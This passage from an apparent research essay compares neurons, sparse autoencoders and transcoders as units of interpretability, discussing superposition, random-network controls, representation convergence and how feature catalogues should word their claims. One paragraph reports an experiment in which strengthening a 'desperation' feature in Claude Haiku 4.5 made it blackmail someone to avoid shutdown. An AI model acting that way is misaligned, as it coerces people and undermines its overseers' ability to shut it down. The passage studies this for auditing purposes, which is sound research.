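When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The chosen neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

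The 1% figure is consistent with older reports of polysemantic neurons. The "John" neuron responds to unrelated inputs, and it passes the new test only because its contribution is the same in both cases. The test is a sensible standard for judging a neuron's effect on the output, but someone who wants to detect text about password cracking still couldn't rely on that neuron alone.

### Was the case for superposition a misreading?

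Cammarata also argues that the evidence that turned the field away from neurons was misread. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread information about cars over several dog neurons. If the network were storing information about cars there, some later neuron would have to combine those dog neurons to recover it. Cammarata now says none does, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

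Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original were easy to interpret, while 99 to 100% were in the new version. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, since networks with more neurons divide cars into finer categories. However, adding neurons changes the network itself, not just how it is described, as enlarging an SAE's dictionary does.

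Two reviews from 2026 are more cautious than Cammarata, but they also present the old evidence as weak. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that neurons can become polysemantic even in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each possible cause of polysemanticity contributes in a real model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls superposition a hypothesis and adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition, so the success of SAEs doesn't confirm the hypothesis either.

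Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues' method for splitting up weights, found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, directions are a good unit for the stream and neurons are a good unit for the MLP blocks, so neither should have replaced the other.

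*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that AlexNet's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most, give more complete and more easily understood explanations than its neurons do. Bau and colleagues had found that AlexNet's neurons match concepts better than random directions do. Both results can be true, because principal components are not random directions. AlexNet is also from 2012, and Cammarata's results suggest that older designs are messier.

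### Replies from critics

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, asking how many neurons each has to keep on every token for the loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share fell with size. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

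| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. Goodfire had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, or 7.8%, but had left alone another expert that processes every token. Counting that one too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on what the token is.

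These numbers undermine the idea that clean neurons make the whole network easy to understand. They don't refute the 90%, because a neuron can have one clear function even if the model needs 286,000 of them on a token. They are also compatible with the sparse circuits that Arora and colleagues found, since choosing between "is" and "are" is a much smaller task than predicting ordinary text.

Another objection concerns the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a network should predict what the network does in new situations, since the dangerous behaviour that interpretability is meant to catch may appear only there. The post suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. This demand is fair,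 and it applies equally to SAEs and transcoders, which learn their dictionaries from a sample of text. A neuron's input and output weights, however, are the same whatever text is used to study it, so a new dataset can show that its description is wrong without changing the neuron.

### A unit that came back

Worrall's reply to the pessimistic induction fits a history in which researchers discard units but keep relations. Neurons don't fit this pattern, because researchers discarded them and then returned to them. If the 2026 studies are right, researchers were wrong to conclude that neurons weren't the parts the network computes with, so the induction loses its first example. A realist about neurons can go further and argue that if the true parts were there all along and researchers spent four years looking elsewhere, there is no need to explain why structure survived the loss of those parts.

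The induction still has other cases. Researchers also made successful predictions with SAEs and transcoders, but most entries in those dictionaries were not the right parts if neurons are. The return of neurons is also a new reason for doubt, because researchers who wrongly gave them up on evidence that looked good could be wrong again to bring them back on evidence less than a year old.

Physics has a famous case of this kind. Isaac Newton thought that light was a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century physicists replaced the particles with waves. In 1905 Albert Einstein brought particles back by arguing that light carries its energy in separate packets, later called photons. But photons differ from Newton's particles. Newton explained refraction by saying that glass pulls the particles in and speeds them up, which makes light 1.5 times faster in glass with a refractive index of 1.5,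 while the wave theory makes it 1.5 times slower. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water than in air, and nobody has gone back to Newton's account. A photon's energy is proportional to its frequency, a quantity from the wave theory. Fresnel's formulas survived as well. In the earlier example glass reflects 4.2% of daylight arriving at 30 degrees, and physicists now say that each photon has a 4.2% chance of bouncing off.

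In physics, the word "particle" came back for a new kind of thing while the relations from the wave period stayed, as a structural realist would hope. The new neuron also differs somewhat from the old one, since researchers now split it by sign, concentrate on its strong activations and often describe it by what it adds. They trace its connections with methods from the SAE and transcoder period. But Newton's particles don't exist, whereas the neuron that researchers record in 2026 is still the output of a nonlinear step, as it was in 2013, and has changed less than their claims about it.

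### Parts or connections?

The best argument for neurons as real parts is that two separate lines of evidence support it. Researchers knew before the 2026 results that the nonlinear step makes the neurons a privileged basis. Transcoders trained without access to the neurons then learned features that matched some of them, and those were the features that recurred. This also partly answers Kyle Stanford's complaint about hindsight, because researchers had reason to expect something of neurons in 2022, when the field was giving up on them.

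A structural realist can reply that the new studies describe a neuron's role only through its relations. Tigges and colleagues identify the role by what activates the neuron and what uses its output. Shone and Dunlap find one meaning in the "John" neuron only by following what it adds to the stream. Even Cammarata's case against the car circuit depends on the claim that no later neuron uses the combination.

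This reply has a stronger version. In the three-neuron block from the first section, neuron A reads along (1, −1) and writes along (0, 2), and neuron B reads along (−1, 1) and writes along (1, 1). If they swap places in the list, along with their weights, the block still turns (2, 1) into (5, 3). So apart from the nonlinear function that all three neurons share, being neuron A consists only of reading along (1, −1) and writing along (0, 2).

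This supports some forms of structuralism but counts against Worrall's. One can reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes but can't in general rotate them, so anyone who knows all the connections also knows which neurons there are. Epistemic structural realism needs a nature that stays hidden when the structure is known, and here nothing is hidden. Ladyman's view that there are no objects behind the structure fits better, and so does plain realism about neurons. It is hard to see how these two views would differ about a network.

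Worrall's position does better with the coarser relations that survived a change of method. Both the transcoder features and the neurons showed a step from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Someone who knew only about that step couldn't work out which neurons carry it, or even whether neurons were the right unit. Such coarse relations may be all a person can take in about a large model. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways to group them. They made their own six groups from 23 neurons, picked by hand out of 257.

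## Whether the retained structure belongs to the network, the data or the method

A relation can survive a change of unit for reasons that have little to do with the network. Both methods start from the same activations, and the input text has its own structure, some of which passes through even an untrained network. Researchers can test for each of these explanations, and some retention that looks impressive turns out to be nearly automatic.

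### What accurate reconstruction guarantees

If a method rebuilds every activation to within a distance ε, the distance between any two rebuilt activations is within 2ε of the distance between the originals, because each rebuilt activation is at most ε from its original. If a second method also rebuilds every activation to within ε, its distances are within 2ε of the originals too, so the two methods' distances differ by at most 4ε. For example, if two activations are 5 apart and ε is 0.1, their rebuilt versions must be between 4.8 and 5.2 apart under both methods.

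The bound doesn't depend on which units the methods use, so it would be the same if one used neurons and the other a dictionary of 16,384 directions. Some of the geometry therefore has to survive simply because both methods reconstruct activations well, and a structural realist can't count that part as a discovery.

How large the part is depends on ε. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs that explained 89.2% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. Explained variance is

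1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

The second term is therefore 0.108, and its square root is 0.33, so the typical error is about 0.33s, where s is the typical distance of an activation from the average. Two activations picked at random are usually about 1.41s apart, while 4ε is 1.31s. The bound therefore allows the distances given by two such SAEs to differ by 93% of the usual distance. It is even looser than this, because ε has to cover the error on the worst activation, which is larger than the typical error. To guarantee agreement to within a tenth of the usual distance, each method would have to explain about 99.9% of the variance.

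In practice two good SAEs should agree much better than that. If an SAE's errors are unrelated to its reconstructions, the mean squared distance between reconstructions is 89.2% of the original, so the typical distance is about 6% shorter. A second SAE of the same quality shortens it by the same amount. At this accuracy, distances are likely but not certain to survive, so their survival is weak evidence.

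The guarantee for nearest neighbours is even weaker. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that an input is guaranteed to keep the same k nearest neighbours if the gap between the distances to its kth and next neighbours is more than twice the largest change in any distance. Here the gap would have to exceed 8ε, or 2.6s, which is greater than the usual distance between two activations.

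The bound covers distances between inputs but not relations among dictionary entries. Two dictionaries can both rebuild an activation perfectly without sharing any direction, as the earlier example of (3, 4) showed. The bound also does not cover links between individual features, as the two triangles with identical tables but different effects showed. Links between whole attention heads are less independent of the bound, since heads pass the same information to one another however one divides them.

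Weight decomposition only partly avoids this problem. With all of its pieces in use, the network computes almost exactly its original activations, so the distances between them survive trivially. When the network uses just the pieces that an input needs, training preserves only the final prediction, so it would be informative if the distances inside the network still survived.

### Networks that have learned nothing

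Testing an untrained network shows how much structure the text, the network's design and the method can produce without learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained token vectors, and in another they randomised those too. As a floor for comparison, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated.

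A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the corresponding feature. The scores for random networks were much closer to those for trained networks than to the floor, which was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. A good description of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature reflects something the network learned.

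Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stay tied to one token or a few. The researchers claim only that the average description score doesn't reveal whether SAEs learn more from a trained network, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

A small example shows how a random network can produce sensible features. Suppose the token vectors store two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one token has 1 unit of the first and 2 of the second. A random matrix might turn (1, 0) into (2, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 3). The token's vector becomes 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 3) = (0, 7). The directions are new, and the cosine between them is 0.14 instead of 0, but the amounts are still 1 and 2. An SAE could find both features in the output, and their descriptions could be correct. Heap and colleagues also found signs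 that a random MLP block can make its inputs look sparser than they were.

One of the more promising relations is joint activity, or which features tend to be active together. Bhalla and colleagues used it successfully to group features that belong to the same curved concept. But joint activity depends only on the amounts, which the random matrix does not change, so two dictionaries may agree about it only because both reflect the same text.

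Reappearance after retraining does much better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of matching thresholds, although descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly. The stability of features in the trained GPT-2 therefore can't come from the SAE method or the text alone. One possible reason for the collapse is that random networks give each token its own direction. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 16,384 features can't cover them all, and different runs may cover different ones. If so, a larger dictionary should be more stable on the random network.

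This control favours realism about the stable features, because it tests features individually and the stable ones pass. A structural realist would need to apply the same control to the region that the unstable features seem to share, and to any relation among features, before relying on either.

Researchers can also put the randomness into the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. In one version they froze the features' directions at their random starting values, and in another they let the directions move only slightly. In a third they froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active.

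| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | SAEs with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The difference in the first row is larger than it looks, since the unexplained part grows from 15% to 21%. The scores in the other rows are nearly equal. Fixing the directions at random also fixes the angles between them, so training can't have put any information about the network into those angles. Learned angles therefore can't explain why such an SAE scores well. At least on these tests, angles between dictionary directions look like a bad candidate for a structural realist who wants the surviving relation to explain the method's success.

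### The dead salmon and the choice of alternative

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. The neuroscientists had run many tests without correcting for their number, which was common practice at the time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers randomised all its weights, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity that correlated with positive or negative opinions. They found some nominally significant correlations, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. Cases are harder when an effect is far above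 chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should say which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what forms it may take and how they measure its mistakes. They should also report its uncertainty and test it against stated alternatives. Random weights are one alternative, but others are equally cheap to build, and each rules out something different:

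| What the researcher changes | A finding that survives doesn't depend on |
|---|---|
| Randomises all the weights | Anything the network learned |
| Randomises everything except the token vectors | Anything learned beyond those vectors |
| Randomises one block | What that block learned |
| Rotates the activations at random | The original axes, such as neurons |
| Uses a checkpoint from early in training | Anything learned later |

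Even when a finding passes all these tests, other explanations may fit the network equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. The paper argues that many explanations of networks aren't identifiable, for two reasons. With methods that predict from activations, including SAEs, the data often fit several answers. Experiments that remove or replace parts may not single out one explanation because a network may have several pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. So causal links still need controls, even though the distance bound doesn't apply to them. Sutter and colleagues showed this when they got perfect scores from random models.

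Structural realism about networks fits these terms quite well. Suppose the data show only that a + b = 5. Neither a nor b is identifiable, but their sum is. A structural realist would say that the units of a network are likewise not identifiable, but some of the relations among them are. The paper takes a pragmatic view, on which explanations are useful models for prediction and control, and describes the search for one true algorithm as a form of scientific realism. But if every explanation that fits the network included the same relation, we would have good reason to believe in that relation and not merely to use it. Two or three methods from the same family, however, provide only a very small sample of the explanations that fit.

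### Agreement between different networks

Comparing networks that share no weights removes one source of automatic agreement. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their evidence included language models and image models that increasingly represented the same items as similar.

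One of their measures is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of 1,024 captioned images, we compare the ten other images that the image model represents most similarly with the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that image's caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those images, the overlap for that item is 0.3. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

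Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities at once. It subtracts the average activation, turns each network's table of dot products into one long list, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that unrelated networks can have high CKA. In a very wide network, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so every table has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For purely random vectors with as many coordinates as there are inputs, CKA is about 0.5. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Both effects make larger models score as more alike even if they aren't.

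To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the best match each time and used the 95th percentile of those scores as the new zero. With a cut-off of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.70 = 0.14. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

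*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances, the overlap between minimum spanning trees (the shortest sets of links that connect all the items). This overlap also tended to rise with the models' ability.

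They then gave a shared neighbour less weight if the two networks put it at different distances. When a 10% difference reduced a neighbour's weight to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value. When a 1% difference was enough to reduce the weight that much, the score fell to 6%. Very roughly, then, the two networks' distances to shared neighbours differ by 10 to 20%. That is less close than it may sound, because in spaces with many dimensions an item's neighbours are often at similar distances anyway.

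Shi and colleagues questioned both re-tests. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeats a local one. They also found that calibrating the best match over layers can remove a real trend, because the best match expected by chance rises with the effective dimension of a model's activations. When they compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA with language-model size kept its sign after calibration. It is still an open question whether networks converge on the whole geometry.

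Neighbour overlap also has problems. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it drops as the collection of items grows if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Shi and colleagues reply that this is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. The overlap stays fairly steady if the percentage is fixed instead. *Back into Plato's Cave* also reports that image and language models agree well on broad classes but less well on the order within a class, and that the link between agreement and ability doesn't extend to recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the link does extend to newer models if the captions are clean and informative. They too found much less agreement between image and language models than between models of the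 same kind.

The best-supported claim is only that different networks match, well above chance, in which items they represent as close to one another. This may be because they were trained on overlapping data, or on data about the same world. Shuffling the captions doesn't test this, since it shows only whether the pairing of image and caption matters. Two untrained networks might also match somewhat, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in both. Random weights would therefore be a better control, especially for two language models that process the same text.

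A more basic limit for a structural realist about features is that this agreement concerns relations among inputs, which we can read off the raw activations before choosing any unit of analysis. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, networks may have captured some of the world's structure, but that wouldn't tell us how the parts of any one network are related.

Comparisons of SAE features across networks address the question more directly. Bricken and colleagues matched features from two small transformers by their activity and found that the features agreed better than neurons did. Junxuan Wang and colleagues matched SAE features across different architectures in 2025. More recent work, such as *SharedSAE* (2026), looks for one dictionary that fits several language models. When features are matched by activity, some of the agreement may again come from the text, and a dictionary trained to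 fit several models will contain shared entries partly because the training requires them. A better test of structural realism would pair features by activity on one set of texts and then check whether they also match in a different relation, such as their effects on later features.

### Tests with a known answer

In a few cases, researchers know what a method ought to find. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) used sequences from processes with hidden states. Suppose a machine prints H 90% of the time in state A and 10% of the time in state B. An ideal observer who starts at 50:50 and sees an H should be 90% sure of A. With three hidden states, the observer's beliefs are three probabilities that add up to 1, which correspond to a point in a triangle. In one of the paper's processes, the points for all possible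 sequences form a fractal.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time, to predict the next token without giving them the hidden states. They then fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) from each network's activations to the ideal beliefs. After this mapping, the cosine similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the correct ones almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. The same procedure worked badly on networks with random weights.

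The near-perfect cosines add less evidence than they seem to, because a map that puts every point close to the right place must also get the similarities between points about right, for much the same reason as in the distance bound. An affine map can also stretch some directions more than others, so the angles inside the network may be quite different. The important findings are that such a simple map exists and that training creates it. The geometry comes from the data, but the network had to learn it, so the structure can sometimes belong to both.

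This result supports structural realism, because two very different designs arrived at the same relations, much as Fresnel's ether and Maxwell's fields led to the same formulas. It is not evidence about units, since the map works however one divides the activations. It also depends on knowing the correct geometry in advance, and nobody knows it for ordinary text.

The methods have done less well in tests with known units. In a separate experiment, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE found only three with a cosine above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others,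 which is more realistic, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

Almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most common ones. This gives selective realists some support, since the features that contributed most to reconstruction were also the ones that were real. But it also means an SAE can reconstruct activations reasonably well while missing more than nine tenths of the true units.

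In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model with known units and trained it on simple children's stories. It has five layers, and each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active on any token. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicted equally well, scoring 0.866 compared with 0.605. The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, again with the right dictionary size and number of active features.

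| Method | Reconstruction error | Average cosine with the closest match to each true output direction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE rebuilt the output with a small error, 0.038, using directions other than the true neurons' output weights, though nothing in its design stopped it from learning those weights. Because the true neurons were known, this confirms that a method can rebuild the output well without finding the network's parts. The transcoder's advantage persisted when the researchers changed its sparsity rule so that it no longer resembled the model's own. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many recurring transcoder features match neurons.

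The researchers also used this model to study a change of unit by training an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block of 8,192. On average, each new neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 old ones. For each old neuron, they recorded the new neurons' average activity when that old neuron was active. Old neurons that were often active together had more similar records than those that rarely were (an average difference of 0.29 compared with 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1).

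A relation among the old units appears to have survived in the new ones, though this result follows partly from how the relation was measured. Two old neurons that are active on many of the same tokens must have similar records whatever the new block is like, because those records are averages over many of the same tokens. A fairer test would use the old neurons' output weights, which are known exactly. One could train several SAEs and transcoders on the sparse block, compute the table of cosines among each method's features, and see whether those tables match the table for the output weights more closely than the individual features match the weights themselves.

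## What a feature catalogue may claim

Most people who use features look them up in a catalogue, a published list of a network's features with descriptions, and never train a dictionary or run a control themselves. They often see little more than a short label. Most entries leave their claim about the feature unclear, so readers can't tell what they can safely conclude.

### What an entry contains

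The website Neuronpedia hosts feature catalogues for many models. One of its entries is feature 26,931 in a dictionary for the first MLP block of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. GPT-4o mini wrote the feature's label, 'instances of the word "featured."' The entry also lists the features with the most similar directions and gives the size of the text sample it is based on, which is 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens.

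The label summarises only a small part of that sample. One labelling method that Neuronpedia describes gives a language model the 24 tokens around a strong activation, the token where the activation peaks, and the ten tokens whose scores the feature raises most. The method leaves out weak activations.

Users can search 50 million units on Neuronpedia by comparing a query with the labels or by running their own text through a model to see which units become active. They can also steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. Neuronpedia's *fall update* describes automating this with an SAE from Goodfire, for example by sending a prompt and getting back its most active features.

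Many catalogue entries come from dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers the company's Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025. The 2024 release included transcoders for one model, which damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs of the same sparsity did, but the labels don't show this. Goodfire's neuron atlas, which accompanies the study by Tigges and colleagues, covers neurons instead of dictionary entries.

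### Four claims an entry could make

| Claim | Evidence needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network computes with this unit | It recurs across runs and methods, has one describable role, and does not recur in a random network | Good for many neurons, partial for stable features, poor for most other dictionary entries |
| This region of activation space matters | Changes within the region affect the output more than equal changes elsewhere | Good for a few concepts, such as temperature; weak for the region of the unstable features |
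| This item has certain relations to others | The same relations, stated beforehand, hold in a second dictionary or under another method | A few circuits, mostly where researchers knew what to look for |
| This label helps people predict or steer | It works on new text and beats a simpler alternative | Good for many entries, though labels score nearly as well on random networks |

Saying that a unit exists has to mean that the network computes with its direction. The direction alone is not enough, because any 768 numbers define one in the smallest GPT-2. Neurons are part of the network's design, so the main doubt about a neuron's entry in the atlas is whether its description is right.

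Neuronpedia relates features by the angle between their directions. That is a poor choice, since the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues gave fixed random directions did almost as well as ordinary ones. Links to later features look more useful. In Anthropic's experiment where Claude ranked similar-looking features, adding the later features improved the score by 0.076, compared with only 0.011 for adding the words that each feature directly promotes and 0.102 for adding both.

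Anthropic also tried this on several features for "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made it resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others didn't. The feature that caused blackmail was linked to later features about acting on desperation, while the others were linked to features about discussing it. An entry that listed these links would help an auditor choose what to monitor.

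A label that predicts well in a test can still mislead in ordinary use. The model that used Goodfire's descriptions predicted neuron activity with 95% accuracy. Suppose its error rate is 5% whether or not the neuron activates, and the neuron activates on one passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 passages, the model would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also pick 4,995 that don't, so only about 2% of its picks would be right.

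### How to word 16,384 entries

A catalogue made from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained could list how often each feature reappeared in their 95 other runs. The example labels below are made up.

| Matches in 95 other runs | Entries | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| 91 or more | about 8,550 | "This direction reappears in nearly every run of this method. It is most active on text about roofs." |
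| 5 to 90 | about 6,200 | "This direction reappeared in 57 of 95 runs. It is most active on text about legal appeals." |
| 4 or fewer | about 1,600 | "This direction rarely reappears, and other runs may divide the same region differently. Here it is most active on words starting with 'Div'." |

None of these means that the network has a feature for roofs. An entry should also list any known exceptions, such as the word "short", on which the "starts with S" feature stayed at zero. Even a direction that appears in every run may fail on the same inputs each time.

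Features in the middle group need individual match rates because they vary so much. If stable features matched in about 99% of runs and unstable ones in about 2%, the overall average of 75% means the middle group averaged about 60%. But that average combines features that reappeared five times with others that reappeared 90 times.

A publisher can give users a rough idea of how reliably each feature reappears by doing five extra runs, rather than 95. A feature that reappears in 96% of runs has about an 82% chance of matching in all five, compared with only about 8% for a feature that reappears in 60% of runs.

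### Consistency as a standard

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues, largely for practical reasons, that researchers should routinely measure whether an SAE's features recur. Labelling features takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels only if the features recur. Steering a model or trying to remove knowledge from it also assumes that the targeted feature is a definite thing. And if a company trains a dictionary on private data, outsiders can't check the labels against that data, so recurrence is one of the few signs of quality they could have.

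The proposed measure pairs the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their average absolute cosine similarity. TopK SAEs on language-model activations scored about 0.80, which Song and colleagues take as a reply to researchers who had given up on stable features.

An average of 0.80 is compatible with a lot of variation, though. If three quarters of the features matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35, the average would still be 0.80. Ignoring signs also makes the scores too high for SAEs, and the two triangles from the earlier example would score a perfect 1.

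Song and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that TopK SAEs can be consistent. Their argument requires that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activation. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) meet this condition when k is 1 but not when k is 2, because 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If two dictionaries meet the condition and both perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples using k features per example, a theorem shows that they are the same apart from the order and scale of their entries.

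The suitable set contains k × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. With 16 features and k = 3, C is 560 and the set has 940,800 examples. With 16,384 features and k = 64, it has about 10³⁶³. So the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a real catalogue, although SAEs may still be consistent with far less data. In a test with 16 planted directions and only 50,000 examples, TopK recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

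In that test the SAE had the right number of features and the right k, but nobody knows the right values for a language model. This may be why the advantage disappeared on GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that an L1 penalty gave more stable features than TopK. Measuring consistency is still a good proposal, and a catalogue could adopt it by printing a consistency score for each entry instead of one average.

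### Counting entries and looking for gaps

Even the number of well-supported features depends on the method. For the same layer of GPT-2 and the same dictionary size, about 8,550 features are stable with TopK and about 13,270 with an L1 penalty. Combining runs doesn't produce a fixed total either. About a quarter of a second run's features would have no match in the first, so adding them would lengthen the catalogue from 16,384 entries to about 20,500, and a third run would lengthen it again.

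Duplicates also inflate the count. The Gemma Scope set for Gemma 2 2B consists of 78 separately trained SAEs, three for each layer. Each has 16,384 features, which makes nearly 1.3 million entries in total, but Grindrod (2026) points out in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that many of the SAEs probably learn the same features.

It is more dangerous to infer that a network lacks a concept because no entry names it. One proposed safety plan is to go through all of a model's features and check that none is harmful. A harmful concept could escape such a check in several ways:

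- The dictionary may leave out much of what the network computes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model predicting no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq added that an SAE could capture only 10% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small amount.
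- Another run might have included the concept. If a feature appears in 60% of runs, a single catalogue has a 40% chance of missing it.
- The text sample may be too small. A feature that activates once in ten million tokens has only about a one in three chance of activating at all in 4.2 million tokens, and without examples it can't get a useful label.
- The label may leave the concept out, as the automatic description of the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied did.

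A model's behaviour can't show that it lacks the concept either. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Even a perfect dictionary would justify the inference only if the network stored everything it has learned as separate features. This is close to the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network does can be broken down into directions with meanings people can understand. If that were true, a large enough catalogue would describe the network completely. Plenty of evidence supports the weaker claim that networks store many properties along directions, but researchers sometimes move from this to the strong hypothesis without justifying the step.

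Since 2024, critics inside the field have given several reasons why the strong version could be wrong. A network might keep a count of how many times it has repeated a step. That count would matter to the computation but would not be a property of the text, so examples of text would not reveal its meaning. A network can also behave as if it knew something that it stores nowhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early, although nothing in the program specified this. The tendency came from how its other rules worked together. If a harmful tendency arose the same way, the catalogue might have no entry for it.

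Defenders could widen the meaning of "feature" to include tendencies like this, but a catalogue of directions would then no longer list all the features.

### Features and the meanings of words

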